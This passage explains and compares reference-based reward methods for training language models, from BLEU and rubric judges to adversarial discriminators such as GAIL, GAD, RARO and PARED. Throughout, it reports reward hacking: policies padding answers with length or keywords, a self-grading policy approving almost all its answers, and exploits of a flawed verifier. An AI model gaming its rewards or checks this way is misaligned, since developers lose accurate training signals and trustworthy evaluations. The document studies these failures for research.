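POLAR's pretraining takes a lot of compute, but developers can also compare an answer with a reference using a few lines of code, an existing language model, or the policy's own probabilities. These methods differ mainly in whether they reward an answer for resembling the reference, agreeing with it in one respect, making it more probable, or being better than it. Their scoring procedure stays the same throughout training, whereas adversarial methods retrain the scorer as the policy changes.

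### Sharing words with the reference

The oldest automatic measures of closeness count shared words. BLEU, the translation score in Jelassi and colleagues' comparison, looks at sequences of one, two, three and four words in the answer and finds what share of each length also occurs in the reference. If p₁ to p₄ are these shares,

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

The brevity penalty is exp(1 − reference length / answer length) when the answer is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise. It keeps a policy from scoring well with only a few words that are likely to match. ROUGE is a family of similar measures. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without gaps, and takes the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this series makes up.

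Suppose the reference is "There are three r's in strawberry". The BLEU column in the table counts only single words and pairs, because neither answer shares a four-word sequence with the reference and both would score zero on full BLEU.

| Answer | Words shared | Pairs shared | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are two r's in strawberry | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Strawberry has three r's | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

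The wrong answer scores about twice as high as the correct one on both measures. POLAR did the opposite in its own strawberry example, where a wrong digit lowered the score five times as much as a rewording did.

BLEU can still work surprisingly well as a reward. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) first checked how often BLEU agreed with people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. Always choosing the longer answer agreed with the users 65.1% of the time. BLEU with five references from different language models agreed 74.2% of the time, close to the 76.7% of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72%, but one from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 60.9%, worse than choosing the longer answer.

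Chang and colleagues then trained three policies on 5,000 prompts using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks graded by a language model.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
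| Copying the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Skywork reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU comes fairly close to the reward model and beats it for Llama. Two of the paper's authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which policy had written them. One judged the BLEU-trained policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties in favour of the BLEU-trained policy, so the second author may have slightly preferred the policy trained with the reward model.

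BLEU can succeed despite the strawberry example because GRPO only needs it to rank the answers that the policy writes. One prompt in Chang and colleagues' examples asks for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better answer labels the two languages and gives the figure 6.1 billion, as the reference does, so it shares more words with the reference. Answers that follow the requested format and get the facts right will often overlap more. Overlap is unreliable when a correct answer can take many forms and a tiny change makes it wrong. BLEU agreed poorly with the reward models on mathematics and reasoning, and most of the training prompts Chang and colleagues chose involved writing.

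Adding other measures can compensate for some of these weaknesses. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions in Chinese with

reward = α₁ × format + α₂ × ROUGE-L + α₃ × reranker + α₄ × judge,

where the α's are weights. The format score checks that the answer has the required parts. The reranker is a model of the kind that search engines use to sort results, and it scores how relevant the answer is to the reference. The judge is a language model that reads the reference and grades the policy's reasoning.

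Their results show that such measures can rank the same two policies differently. They trained one policy only by making its above-average answers more likely, and another only by making its below-average answers less likely. On a test set of patients' questions, the first policy scored 0.147 on ROUGE-L and 0.688 with the reranker, while the second scored 0.194 and 0.792. But a language-model judge gave the first policy 0.783 and the second 0.544. The first policy has the higher plain average of the three scores, but the second would win if the judge counted for less than about 24% of the total and the other two shared the rest equally. Anyone using a mixed reward therefore still has to decide how much each kind of closeness should count.

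Zeng and colleagues' main contribution is a way to counter the loss of variety during training. Their method gives above-average answers less weight when the policy's output becomes more predictable and more weight when it becomes less predictable. On a set of urology questions, this raised the best ROUGE-L score among eight answers to 0.360, from 0.344 with ordinary GRPO.

### Agreeing on the final answer

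An answer verifier gives a reward of 1 if the policy's final answer matches the reference's and 0 otherwise, with no partial credit for resemblance. A program can often compare numbers, but comparing phrases or algebraic expressions may require a language model.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often verifiers are right. It contains 1,000 reasoning questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and at least two people checked every label. A harder set contains 1,000 responses on which five strong language models had split three to two. Of these responses, 709 were wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would be right 70.9% of the time.

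| Verifier | Ordinary set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Math-Verify (a program) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| CompassVerifier-7B (trained to verify) | 91.8% | 85.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |

Math-Verify scores 85.6% on numeric answers in the ordinary set but only 51.6% on free text, hardly better than guessing. Its respectable score on the hard set probably comes from rejecting anything it can't match. Language models do much better on the ordinary set, but on the hard set Qwen3-8B scores no better than it would by rejecting every answer. Yan and colleagues observed that larger models tended to accept wrong answers in these hard cases.

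Even a small verifier error rate can matter when the policy is weak. Suppose a policy solves 10% of its problems and the verifier misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The verifier then accepts right answers to 9.5% of the problems and wrong answers to 4.5%, so nearly a third of the rewarded answers are wrong. A policy can also learn to write wrong answers that a language-model verifier is especially likely to accept.

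Even a perfect verifier would establish only that the answer agrees with the reference. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when George Orwell wrote *1984*. A source document correctly gives 1949 as the year of publication. An answer of 1949 agrees with the document but is wrong, because Orwell wrote the novel in 1948.

### Covering the reference's main points

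For longer answers, developers can break the reference into several points and check each one. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, did this with a method they call RLVRR. Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that an answer should cover and picks out keywords for each from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference. During training, a program scores each key point by

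longest series of keywords in the same order in both texts / length of the longer keyword list,

and averages the results to get a content score.

Suppose the reference mentions spice, sandworms and politics, in that order, and an answer mentions spice, politics, sandworms and then spice again. The longest series of keywords that both share in the same order has two keywords, and the longer list has four, so the answer scores 0.5. The answer contains every keyword, but it loses points for the order and the repetition.

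GPT-4o-mini also writes short programs that check the answer's style, including its length and formatting, and gives each check a weight. The final reward is the average of the content and style scores. When there are several references, the program uses the best match for each key point.

The method's performance depends heavily on the formula for the content score. When Jiang, Wang and colleagues replaced it with the percentage of keywords that appeared in the answer, the policy learned to write extremely long answers that included more keywords. It averaged 17.8 on five open-ended benchmarks, compared with 31.1 for the original method. Removing the content score entirely gave 18.1, choosing the keywords at random gave 27.0, and removing the style score gave 28.3.

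The order-sensitive formula prevented that way of cheating, but an answer could still use all the right keywords in the right order and get the relation between them backwards. The method doesn't seem to have made the policy's answers unusually alike, since five answers to the same prompt overlapped about as much as those of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model.

A rubric can express requirements that keywords can't. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model reads the reference and writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. A judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and

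reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. If stating the correct count of r's is essential and spelling the word out is optional, a correct answer that doesn't spell the word out scores 1.0 / 1.3 = 0.77, while a wrong answer that does scores 0.23. Unlike with POLAR, developers can see and change how much form counts compared with accuracy.

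In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. The table shows how this version compared with simpler methods on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that doctors wrote grading criteria for.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge without a reference | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference | 31.7% |
| Judge with a rubric written without a reference | 32.0% |
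| Judge with a rubric written from a reference | 35.9% |
| Judge with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The reference adds 7.8 points when the judge reads it directly and 3.9 when it is used only to write the rubric. Turning the reference into a rubric scores 4.2 points higher than showing it to the judge. But the test may favour rubrics, because HealthBench also grades answers with them, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing.

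A rubric written from a reference can be less tied to the reference's style than a direct comparison. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) uses yes-or-no criteria of this kind partly for this reason. An answer in completely different words can get full marks, but it gets no extra credit for strengths the rubric doesn't list.

Partial credit causes a different problem. An answer that meets two of three requirements earns two thirds of the reward, even if failing the third makes it useless. But averaging verdicts over several criteria also reduces noise. If a judge makes independent errors on K criteria, the variance of the average verdict is at most 1/(4K), which is 0.025 for ten criteria, compared with up to 0.25 for a single verdict. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) proved in *Soft-SVeRL* that a checklist gives a better training signal than a single verdict when this reduction in noise outweighs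 the bias from partial credit. They studied checklists that a language model writes from the prompt alone, but their argument applies equally to checklists from a reference.

In experiments, checklist rewards raised scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by up to 11.1 points. When the policy graded its own answers without safeguards, it learned to approve nearly all of them, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps.

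Some rubrics also give an answer credit for avoiding faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula that gives faults negative weights and credits an answer for each fault the judge doesn't find. If faults make up a quarter of the total weight, a blank answer earns 0.25. This is harmless as long as fuller answers earn more, but it can favour answers that say little on prompts where the policy often makes mistakes.

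### Making the reference more probable

Likelihood rewards use the policy's own probabilities, whereas the methods so far need a program or another model to examine the policy's answer. The policy first reasons about the question. The software then puts the reference where the final answer would go and records the probability the policy gives each reference token. Reasoning that makes the reference more probable gets a higher reward.

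*RLPR* (2025) uses the average of these token probabilities as the reward. If a reference has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the reward is 0.6. Multiplying them would give 0.07, so a single unlikely token could bring the reward close to zero. In the strawberry example, reasoning that lists the letters correctly might raise the probability of "three" from 0.5 to 0.95, while reasoning that misses an r might lower it to 0.1. The probabilities change as the policy learns, although the scoring formula is fixed.

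Rewarding the logarithm of the probability keeps more variety in the answers than rewarding the probability itself. Suppose, as before, that the target answers A 60% of the time and B 40%. Rewarding the probability leads to the same collapse as exact matching. If the policy gives A with probability a after its reasoning, the average logarithm is 0.6 ln(a) + 0.4 ln(1 − a). This is highest when a is 0.6, so rewarding the logarithm preserves the target's proportions, as copying does.

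RLPR and a similar method from 2025, VeriFree, do not need a verifier, but Jiang, Wang and colleagues point out that the experiments on both methods used references of only about ten words. A long reference is harder to predict because many of its words reflect arbitrary choices, and because reasoning that leads to a different but equally good essay may make the reference less probable.

*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to creative writing with two rewards. One ranks the complete outputs for a prompt by how probable each makes the reference, then gives each output the fraction of the others that it beats, so an output that beats 12 of 15 others earns 0.8. Ranking removes the effect of some references being much harder to predict than others. But it loses the advantage that logarithms had in the two-answer example, because the output that most favours A would win 60%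 of the comparisons.

The other reward encourages the policy to reconsider. It is tanh(n/τ), where n is the number of reasoning steps that contain words such as "wait" or "but" and make the reference more probable, and τ controls how quickly the reward levels off. If τ is 2, one such step earns 0.46, two earn 0.76 and four earn 0.96, so further steps add little.

The formula counts only increases, so a policy can earn credit without making the reference more likely overall. For example, the logarithm of the reference's probability might fall from −50 to −60, return to −50, and then do the same again. If both recoveries contain a "wait", the policy earns credit for two useful reflections. Jiang, Fan and colleagues didn't report this exact behaviour, but they found that using this reward alone lowered a creative writing score from 72.9 to 68.6, and suggested that it might encourage superficial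 overthinking.

Training Qwen3-8B on 20,000 examples of reasoning raised its average on six tests from 52.6 to 55.2. Reinforcement learning with OPERA's rewards then raised it to 57.2. About two thirds of the second increase came from one test of long-form writing, where the score rose from 42.0 to 49.8.

A rubric reward did worse than OPERA on all four writing tests used to compare them. But it also left the policy worse than before reinforcement learning on three of the four, so the comparison may not have used a strong version of the rubric reward.

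### Beating the reference

All of these rewards treat the reference as something to match. It can also serve as an opponent. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, used this approach to train a companion chatbot to respond with empathy. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote replies of varying quality, and the researchers chose ones rated 3 out of 5 as references. A trained judge compared the policy's reply with the reference:

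reward = 1 if the judge thinks the policy's reply is better, and 0 otherwise.

An answer that is better than the reference therefore earns more than a copy of it. But the reward doesn't depend on how much better the answer is, so a policy that already beats the reference every time can learn nothing more from that prompt. Zhang and colleagues removed prompts on which the policy beat the reference too easily.

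They also tested whether a reference could make an ordinary reward model harder to exploit. They fine-tuned WorldPM-72B, the strongest of POLAR's ordinary rivals, on their own preference data, and it then chose the better reply 98% of the time on a test set. But the better replies in its training data were usually longer. With its raw score as the reward, the policy began to write longer and longer replies after about 3,000 samples, while the reward climbed steeply. With WorldPM's estimate of the chance that the reply would beat a fixed, high-quality reference as the reward, replies began to lengthen at about 4,000 samples.

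The Bradley-Terry formula may explain why the reference would delay reward hacking but not prevent it. If WorldPM uses this formula to calculate the chance of winning, the chance depends only on the reply's score minus the reference's. The reference's score is constant for each prompt, so the replies stay in the same order. If WorldPM scores a longer reply higher, that reply still gets the higher reward. The sigmoid in the formula only reduces the gain from raising a score that is already well above the reference's. When the reference scores 2, raising a reply's score from 5 to 8 raises its chance of winning only from 0.95 to 0.998. GRPO, one of the two algorithms that the researchers used, can partly undo this reduction because it divides the rewards by their spread within each group of answers, which magnifies small differences.

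Turning the chance of winning into a win or loss delayed the problem further. Once every reply in a group wins, they all get the same reward, so training no longer pushes the policy toward even longer replies. Zhang and colleagues explain the delay differently, saying that a yes-or-no reward is closer to how people compare answers.

Their judge, which reasons about both replies before deciding, showed no such spike in reward. This result doesn't isolate the effect of using a reference, because the judge was a different kind of model and they combined its reward with another for sounding human. The delay from 3,000 to 4,000 samples is a better test, since both runs used WorldPM, but a single comparison doesn't show how much the timing varies between runs.

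### The methods side by side

These results are hard to compare across papers because the policies, prompts and tests differ. Jiang, Wang and colleagues ran several of the methods under the same conditions, with 10,000 prompts and references from GPT-4o-mini. The table shows average scores on five open-ended benchmarks and the extra time each training step takes compared with giving the smaller policy random rewards.

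| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Copying | 26.7 | 36.3 | – |
| Copying, ten times the data | 30.5 | 38.5 | – |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 0.7% |
| RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 | 6.4% |
| Rubric with GPT-4o-mini as judge | 28.3 | 37.2 | 6.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (no reference) | 28.8 | 37.3 | 8.3% |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 0.7% |

BLEU does worse than copying here and trails the reward model by 5 to 6 points. The gap was at most 2.4 points in Chang and colleagues' experiments, which used an older Skywork model and prompts selected because the policy started with a low BLEU score on them. BLEU's success may well depend on choosing suitable prompts.

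RLPR barely beats copying, which fits the concern about long references. RLVRR does best and adds almost no training time, though extracting the points beforehand cost $21.36 in GPT-4o-mini fees. It also leads the other reinforcement learning methods on IFEval, where programs rather than a language model check the answers. However, RLVRR's own developers ran this comparison, and its lead over copying with ten times the data is only 0.6 and 1.3 points.

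RLVRR also worked well alongside a verifier, so developers can use different rewards for different kinds of prompts. When the 3-billion-parameter policy was trained on half mathematics problems scored by a verifier and half open-ended prompts scored by RLVRR, it averaged 51.9 on mathematics and 30.7 on open-ended requests. Training on mathematics alone gave the same 51.9 but only 22.6 on open-ended requests.

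None of these experiments included POLAR, so they can't show whether its compute-heavy pretraining works better than a checklist or a set of keywords. The table below compares how the methods work.

| Method | What it uses besides the answer | What is learned | Cost | Does it reward surpassing the reference? | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Reference | Nothing | Very low | No | A wrong number may cost less than a rewording |
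| Mixed scores | Prompt and reference | Nothing new, but needs a reranker and a judge | Calls to two models per answer | Only through the judge | The result depends on the weights |
| Verifier | Question and reference answer | Nothing for a program; some models train on labelled answers | Very low for a program, otherwise a model call | No | Accepts some wrong answers and ignores other qualities |
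| Extracted points | Keywords and style checks from the reference | Nothing | One-time extraction, then very low | No | Long answers full of keywords, if order and repetition don't count |
| Rubric | Prompt and criteria from the reference | Nothing new, but needs a judge | One-time writing, then judge calls | Only on the listed criteria | Partial credit for answers that miss something vital |
| Likelihood of the reference | Prompt, reference and the policy's reasoning | Nothing separate from the policy | Extra passes through the policy | No | Can penalise reasoning that leads to a different good answer |
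| Beating the reference | Prompt and reference | A judge or reward model, from preferences | Training the judge, then model calls | Yes, but wins soon count equally or nearly so | Can delay reward hacking without stopping it |
| POLAR | Prompt and reference | A measure of similarity, from authorship and human rankings | Very expensive pretraining, then one pass per answer | Not on the same prompt | Can mark down a correct answer for its format |

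## Discriminators retrained as the policy changes

POLAR learns to compare texts once, then scores answers with the same parameters in every training run. An older approach trains a discriminator for one task and keeps retraining it as the policy improves. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced the best-known version, GAIL, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, to train simulated robots from recordings of an expert, with no reward and no chance to ask the expert for more. They adapted an idea from image generation, where one network learns to make pictures that another can't tell from real ones.

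### A classifier that follows the policy

Let D be the classifier's estimate of the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, which changes the signs but not the method.) The classifier and the policy push the following quantity in opposite directions:

average of ln D over the expert's behaviour + average of ln(1 − D) over the policy's behaviour.

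The classifier raises the objective by distinguishing the expert's behaviour from the policy's. The policy affects only the second average, which it lowers by producing behaviour that the classifier classifies as the expert's. In each round, the policy acts, the classifier updates on the new behaviour and the expert's recordings, and the policy takes a small step towards behaviour with a higher D.

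For any given policy, the best possible classifier is

D = p_expert / (p_expert + p_policy),

where the two p's are the probabilities of the behaviour under the expert and under the policy. Take the earlier target that answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, and suppose the policy has drifted to answering A 90% of the time. The best classifier gives A a D of 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4 and B a D of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. B now earns more, although the target prefers A, because the policy gives B too rarely. If the policy overshoots and answers A only 30% of the time, the retrained classifier gives A 0.67 and B 0.36, and the push reverses. This corrects the collapse that rewarding plain closeness causes, much as subtracting the policy's similarity to itself does.

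The correction depends on retraining. If developers froze the classifier when the policy was at 90%, B would permanently keep its higher reward. Without a penalty, the best policy would then always answer B.

When the policy matches the target, D is 0.5 for both answers and the reward is flat. Ho and Ermon show that the best classifier's result measures, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that is zero only when two distributions are equal. Training should therefore stop when the reward is flat. In practice, a classifier trained on limited samples never outputs exactly 0.5 everywhere, so near the target the policy is rewarded mostly for noise. GRPO can make this worse because it magnifies small differences in reward.

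Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the humanoid task, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while directly copying the expert's actions never got above 60%. Copying needed less data on one task, reaching for a point with a robot arm. GAIL needed few recordings but a lot of practice, about as much as it took to train the expert on the true reward.

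### One discriminator for every task, or one for each

A GAIL classifier learns its target during training and then takes only the behaviour it scores as input, so it has to be trained separately for each target. POLAR also takes a reference that sets the target, so a developer can change the target by supplying new references. Dou and colleagues stress this difference, describing earlier discriminators as methods for imitating an expert on a single task.

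The ideal scores also differ. From the formula for D, an ideal GAIL classifier gives an answer odds of p_expert / p_policy, so the answer's score falls as the policy gives it more often. POLAR's ideal score divides by the answer's probability under the other models in its pretraining pool. That probability doesn't change as the policy trains, so POLAR's scores don't become equal across answers when the policy reaches the target.

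A frozen score also keeps its mistakes, which leaves it open to reward hacking. Retraining can teach the discriminator that the answers exploiting a mistake come from the policy, but it also changes the reward while the policy is learning from it. A discriminator that learns too fast may reject everything the policy writes, and one that learns too slowly gives poor guidance.

### Imitating a stronger model

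An early language-model version did not retrain the discriminator. According to *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026), Sun and van der Schaar's *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) trained a discriminator to tell a policy's answers before supervised fine-tuning from its answers afterwards. Sun and van der Schaar took both sets from the same policy, instead of comparing its answers with the demonstrations, to reduce the risk that the discriminator would learn who wrote a text rather than what made it good. They then froze the discriminator, used it to pick the best of several answers, and left repeated retraining to future work.

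Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, retrained the discriminator as the policy changed. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), trains a smaller model, the policy, on answers from GPT-5-Chat, whose internal probabilities are not public. The discriminator starts as a copy of the policy with an added layer that outputs a score. It learns through the Bradley-Terry loss to score GPT-5-Chat's answer above the policy's answer to the same prompt, and its score is the policy's reward. Unlike POLAR, it scores each answer without the other in its input.

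Both models warm up for one pass through the data, while the policy learns to copy GPT-5-Chat's answers and the discriminator learns to tell the policy's answers from GPT-5-Chat's. They then train against each other for two more passes. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, GAD scored 50.8 on held-out chat prompts, compared with 49.2 for copying alone. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up erased that gain, lowering GAD's score to 49.0.

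GPT-4o gave these scores by comparing each answer with one it wrote itself, and a score of 50 means the two are equally good. The table shows the scores and average answer length for the largest policy, which has 14 billion parameters.

| Source of the answers | Score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 51.7 | 329 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 50.0 | 322 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, copying | 50.6 | 319 |
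| Qwen2.5-14B, GAD | 52.1 | 439 |

The policy scored slightly higher than GPT-5-Chat, the model it learned from, on this test set and the three others. The POLAR experiments don't include such a comparison between a policy and its source. But the result is weak evidence that the policy surpassed GPT-5-Chat, because its answers were a third longer and language-model judges often favour length. Chi and colleagues also used GPT-4o scores to choose which checkpoint to report. In almost every human comparison, annotators preferred GAD's answers to those of the original or copying-trained model more than half the time, but they didn't compare GAD's answers with GPT-5-Chat's.

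In the experiment most directly relevant to POLAR, Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator for two passes on answers from a policy that had finished its warm-up, then froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the policy was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept retraining the discriminator, they saw no such runaway growth in thousands of steps, although the lengths in the table suggest that retraining didn't keep the policy's answers to the length of GPT-5-Chat's.

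GAD also took little compute. Training the 14-billion-parameter policy and its discriminator took about 30 hours on 16 GPUs, or 480 GPU-hours. Pretraining the larger POLAR model took roughly 330 times as many GPU-hours. Developers who download POLAR don't have to repeat that pretraining, so the comparison matters mainly to someone deciding which kind of discriminator to build.

### Remembering the policy's earlier answers

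A discriminator that trains only on the policy's latest answers can forget mistakes that the policy has temporarily stopped making. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues addressed this in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (September 2026) by filling half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from recent steps. The policy still trains only on fresh answers.

They prove that the ideal score under GAD's loss is, up to a constant for each prompt,

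ln( target's probability of the answer / probability of the answer among the policy's texts in the discriminator's batch ).

In the two-answer example, suppose the policy has just jumped from answering A 50% of the time to 90%. With only fresh answers, B's score exceeds A's by ln 6, or 1.79. If half the policy's texts in the batch come from before the jump, A makes up 70% of them and the gap shrinks to 0.44, so a sudden change in the policy causes a smaller swing in the reward. But with this history, A and B score the same when the policy answers A 70% of the time, instead of the correct 60%. This error fades only if the history stays recent, and Ma and colleagues' store holds only about 16 steps' worth of comparisons.

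They trained a Qwen and a Llama policy on the same GPT-5-Chat answers that Chi and colleagues used, and had three language models judge the results on four test sets. Using the history raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over ordinary GAD, depending on the policy and judge. It scored higher in all 24 comparisons, though they share prompts and so aren't independent. In one run of 748 updates, the number of times the discriminator did worse than chance fell from six to one.

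Their work also tests GAD independently. With Qwen, ordinary GAD beat copying by an average of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.9 points, depending on the judge. With Llama, it won by 1.1 to 2.4 points. The advantage seems real, but for Qwen its size varies a lot between judges.

The ordinary GAD discriminator in that run still picked out GPT-5-Chat's answer 89% of the time on average. So a policy can score almost as well as its target while remaining easy to recognise. This policy was still far from a perfect match, the point at which the reward should in theory become flat.

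### Critics that read both answers

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) found in *Escaping the Verifier* that, as the policy approached its target, a classifier looking at one answer at a time drifted towards random guessing and made training unstable. Their method, RARO, instead shows a critic the expert's answer and the policy's answer side by side. The critic reasons about them, then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. Reinforcement learning trains a single language model to act as both policy and critic.

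The policy gets a reward of 1 if the critic picks its answer as the expert's. The critic gets 1 for choosing correctly, and both get a smaller reward for a tie. In one of the best settings, the critic got 0.55 for a tie, so its expected reward is higher for declaring a tie whenever its chance of choosing correctly is below 55%. When the answers are equally good, the critic can therefore declare a tie each time instead of guessing at random, which removes much of the noise from the policy's reward.

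Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, on general mathematics, and on poetry. The table shows accuracy for the first two and, for poetry, how often GPT-5 preferred the policy's poem to a human expert's. The Countdown policy has 1.5 billion parameters and the others have 7 billion.

| Training | Countdown | Mathematics | Poetry |
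|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Copying | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Likelihood of the expert's answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

Without a program that checks answers, RARO comes close to the verifier on Countdown and recovers more than half of the verifier's gain in mathematics. This may be partly because the critic sees the expert's answer. In mathematics, a critic that can compare two results is partly verifying the answer. The critic's reasoning also seems essential. When Cai and colleagues removed it for a smaller policy, accuracy in mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as copying. When the critic looked at one answer at a time, accuracy was 36.9%.

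Of the retrained discriminators here, RARO's critic is the most like POLAR, because it reads a reference whenever it scores an answer. But it writes out its reasoning for every comparison, so it uses more compute per answer.

### Combining a discriminator with a verifier

Where a verifier does exist, a discriminator can supply what it leaves out. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two:

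reward = (1 if the answer passes the verifier, otherwise 0) × D.

VARL gives no reward to a wrong answer, however human it looks, and gives a correct answer more reward if the discriminator classifies it as human-written.

One of their tasks was to fix faulty programs. People usually fix a bug by changing a few words, but a policy rewarded only for passing tests learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. VARL raised the share of successful fixes from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits about as small as people's. Training with the discriminator alone also kept the edits small but didn't raise the success rate. Damani and colleagues conclude that edit size is easy to learn from examples, whereas correctness is only implicit in them.

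This fits the concern that a discriminator can reward answers that look good but lack substance. RARO's gains in mathematics show that this doesn't have to happen, but its critic had an expert's answer to compare with and could reason before deciding. VARL's discriminator received the problem, the faulty program and one proposed fix.

In another task, Damani and colleagues used a deliberately flawed verifier. A policy trained on the verifier alone exploited the flaw, while VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. The human examples evidently made the exploit easy to recognise, since people hadn't used it. For story writing, a language model that compared each story with a human one replaced the verifier, and the win rate rose from 2% to 22% under a different judge. The discriminator read summaries of the stories instead of the full texts. According to Wiliński and colleagues, discriminators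 that read whole stories had relied on length and made training unstable.

### PARED's eight features

Wiliński and colleagues restrict the discriminator much further. Their method, PARED, describes every response with eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from the language model Gemma 3 27B
- five numbers for how much of the response belongs to each of five topics, which a standard statistical method finds from word counts
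- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 inputs in all. It multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies the sigmoid to get D. The reward is ln D. Anyone can read the weights and see what raises the score, which is impossible with POLAR's billions of parameters. But the discriminator can't reward anything the eight numbers don't measure. At best, it can detect whether the averages of the 44 inputs match.

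GPT-5.1 wrote the examples, although the paper's title suggests they came from people. It answered 2,000 prompts twice, once with instructions to address adults and once with stricter instructions for children, giving 4,000 demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues trained a separate discriminator for each audience and used both to train a single Qwen2.5-3B policy, with the audience labeled in each prompt. The same feature can therefore count differently for the two groups without anyone setting the weights by hand, although someone still has to write GPT-5.1's instructions for each group.

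Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained policies' responses with the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged each pair in both orders, and the percentages exclude pairs where its choice changed with the order.

| Training | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| PARED alone | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| Copying, then direct reward | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
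| Copying, then Direct Preference Optimization | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| Copying, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |

The "direct reward" is the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no discriminator. Maximising it after copying made the policy worse, while PARED improved the policy for both audiences. This suggests that learning how the demonstrations balance the features works better than maximising two of them. With a Gemma policy, however, direct reward after copying did better than PARED, winning 75.9% against the original compared with 61.8%.

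It isn't clear that PARED's best result came from moving closer to the demonstrations. After the Qwen policy learned to copy GPT-5.1's responses, the discriminator could hardly tell the two models apart. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random demonstration higher than a random policy response, was 0.52, where 0.50 means no difference. During PARED training, the distance between the features of the policy's responses and those of the demonstrations grew from 0.0075 to 0.0236, even as the policy won more comparisons. The policy's responses also became longer than the demonstrations, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have favoured length or style.

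Another of their checks suggests that even eight simple features partly capture which model wrote a response. A discriminator separated GPT-5.1's demonstrations from another model's responses with an AUC of 0.875. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, with and without the special instructions, the AUC was only 0.676. Much of the difference in the first comparison apparently came from which model wrote the responses rather than from the behaviour the instructions asked for.

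### Freezing PARED's discriminator

To find out what retraining contributes, Wiliński and colleagues repeated the training with a discriminator that they fitted once and then froze. They also ran both versions without the length feature. The table gives win rates against the original model for both audiences combined.

| Features and starting point | Frozen | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| All eight, original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
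| All eight, after copying | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length, original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length, after copying | 83.7% | 84.6% |

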